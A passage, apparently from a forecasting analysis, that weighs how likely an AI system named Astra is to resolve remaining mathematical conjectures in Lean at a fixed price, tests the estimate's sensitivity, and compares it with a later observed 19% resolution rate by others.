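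The result is not very sensitive to the judgements. If effort cuts the first two groups to a quarter and structure makes no difference, the final chance is about 0.15%. If effort makes no difference and structure doubles those groups, it is about 1.4%. The assumption that Astra never resolves the remaining conjectures matters just as much, since its 172 failures are compatible with an average rate of up to 1.7%. Any estimate from 0.1% to 2% would be defensible.

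The estimate covers only proofs and disproofs written in Lean at this price. Astra may do better with a budget of thousands of dollars, as it did on #1, where one of the two successes cost $1,384.

The estimate could be far too low for any other system. By 29 October, solutions had appeared for 12 of the conjectures that Astra had failed to resolve, or 19%. This suggests that the chance of someone resolving a typical one within two months was closer to one in five than to one in 200. Nobody had the 19% figure on 1 September or could have derived it from three failed runs by Astra.
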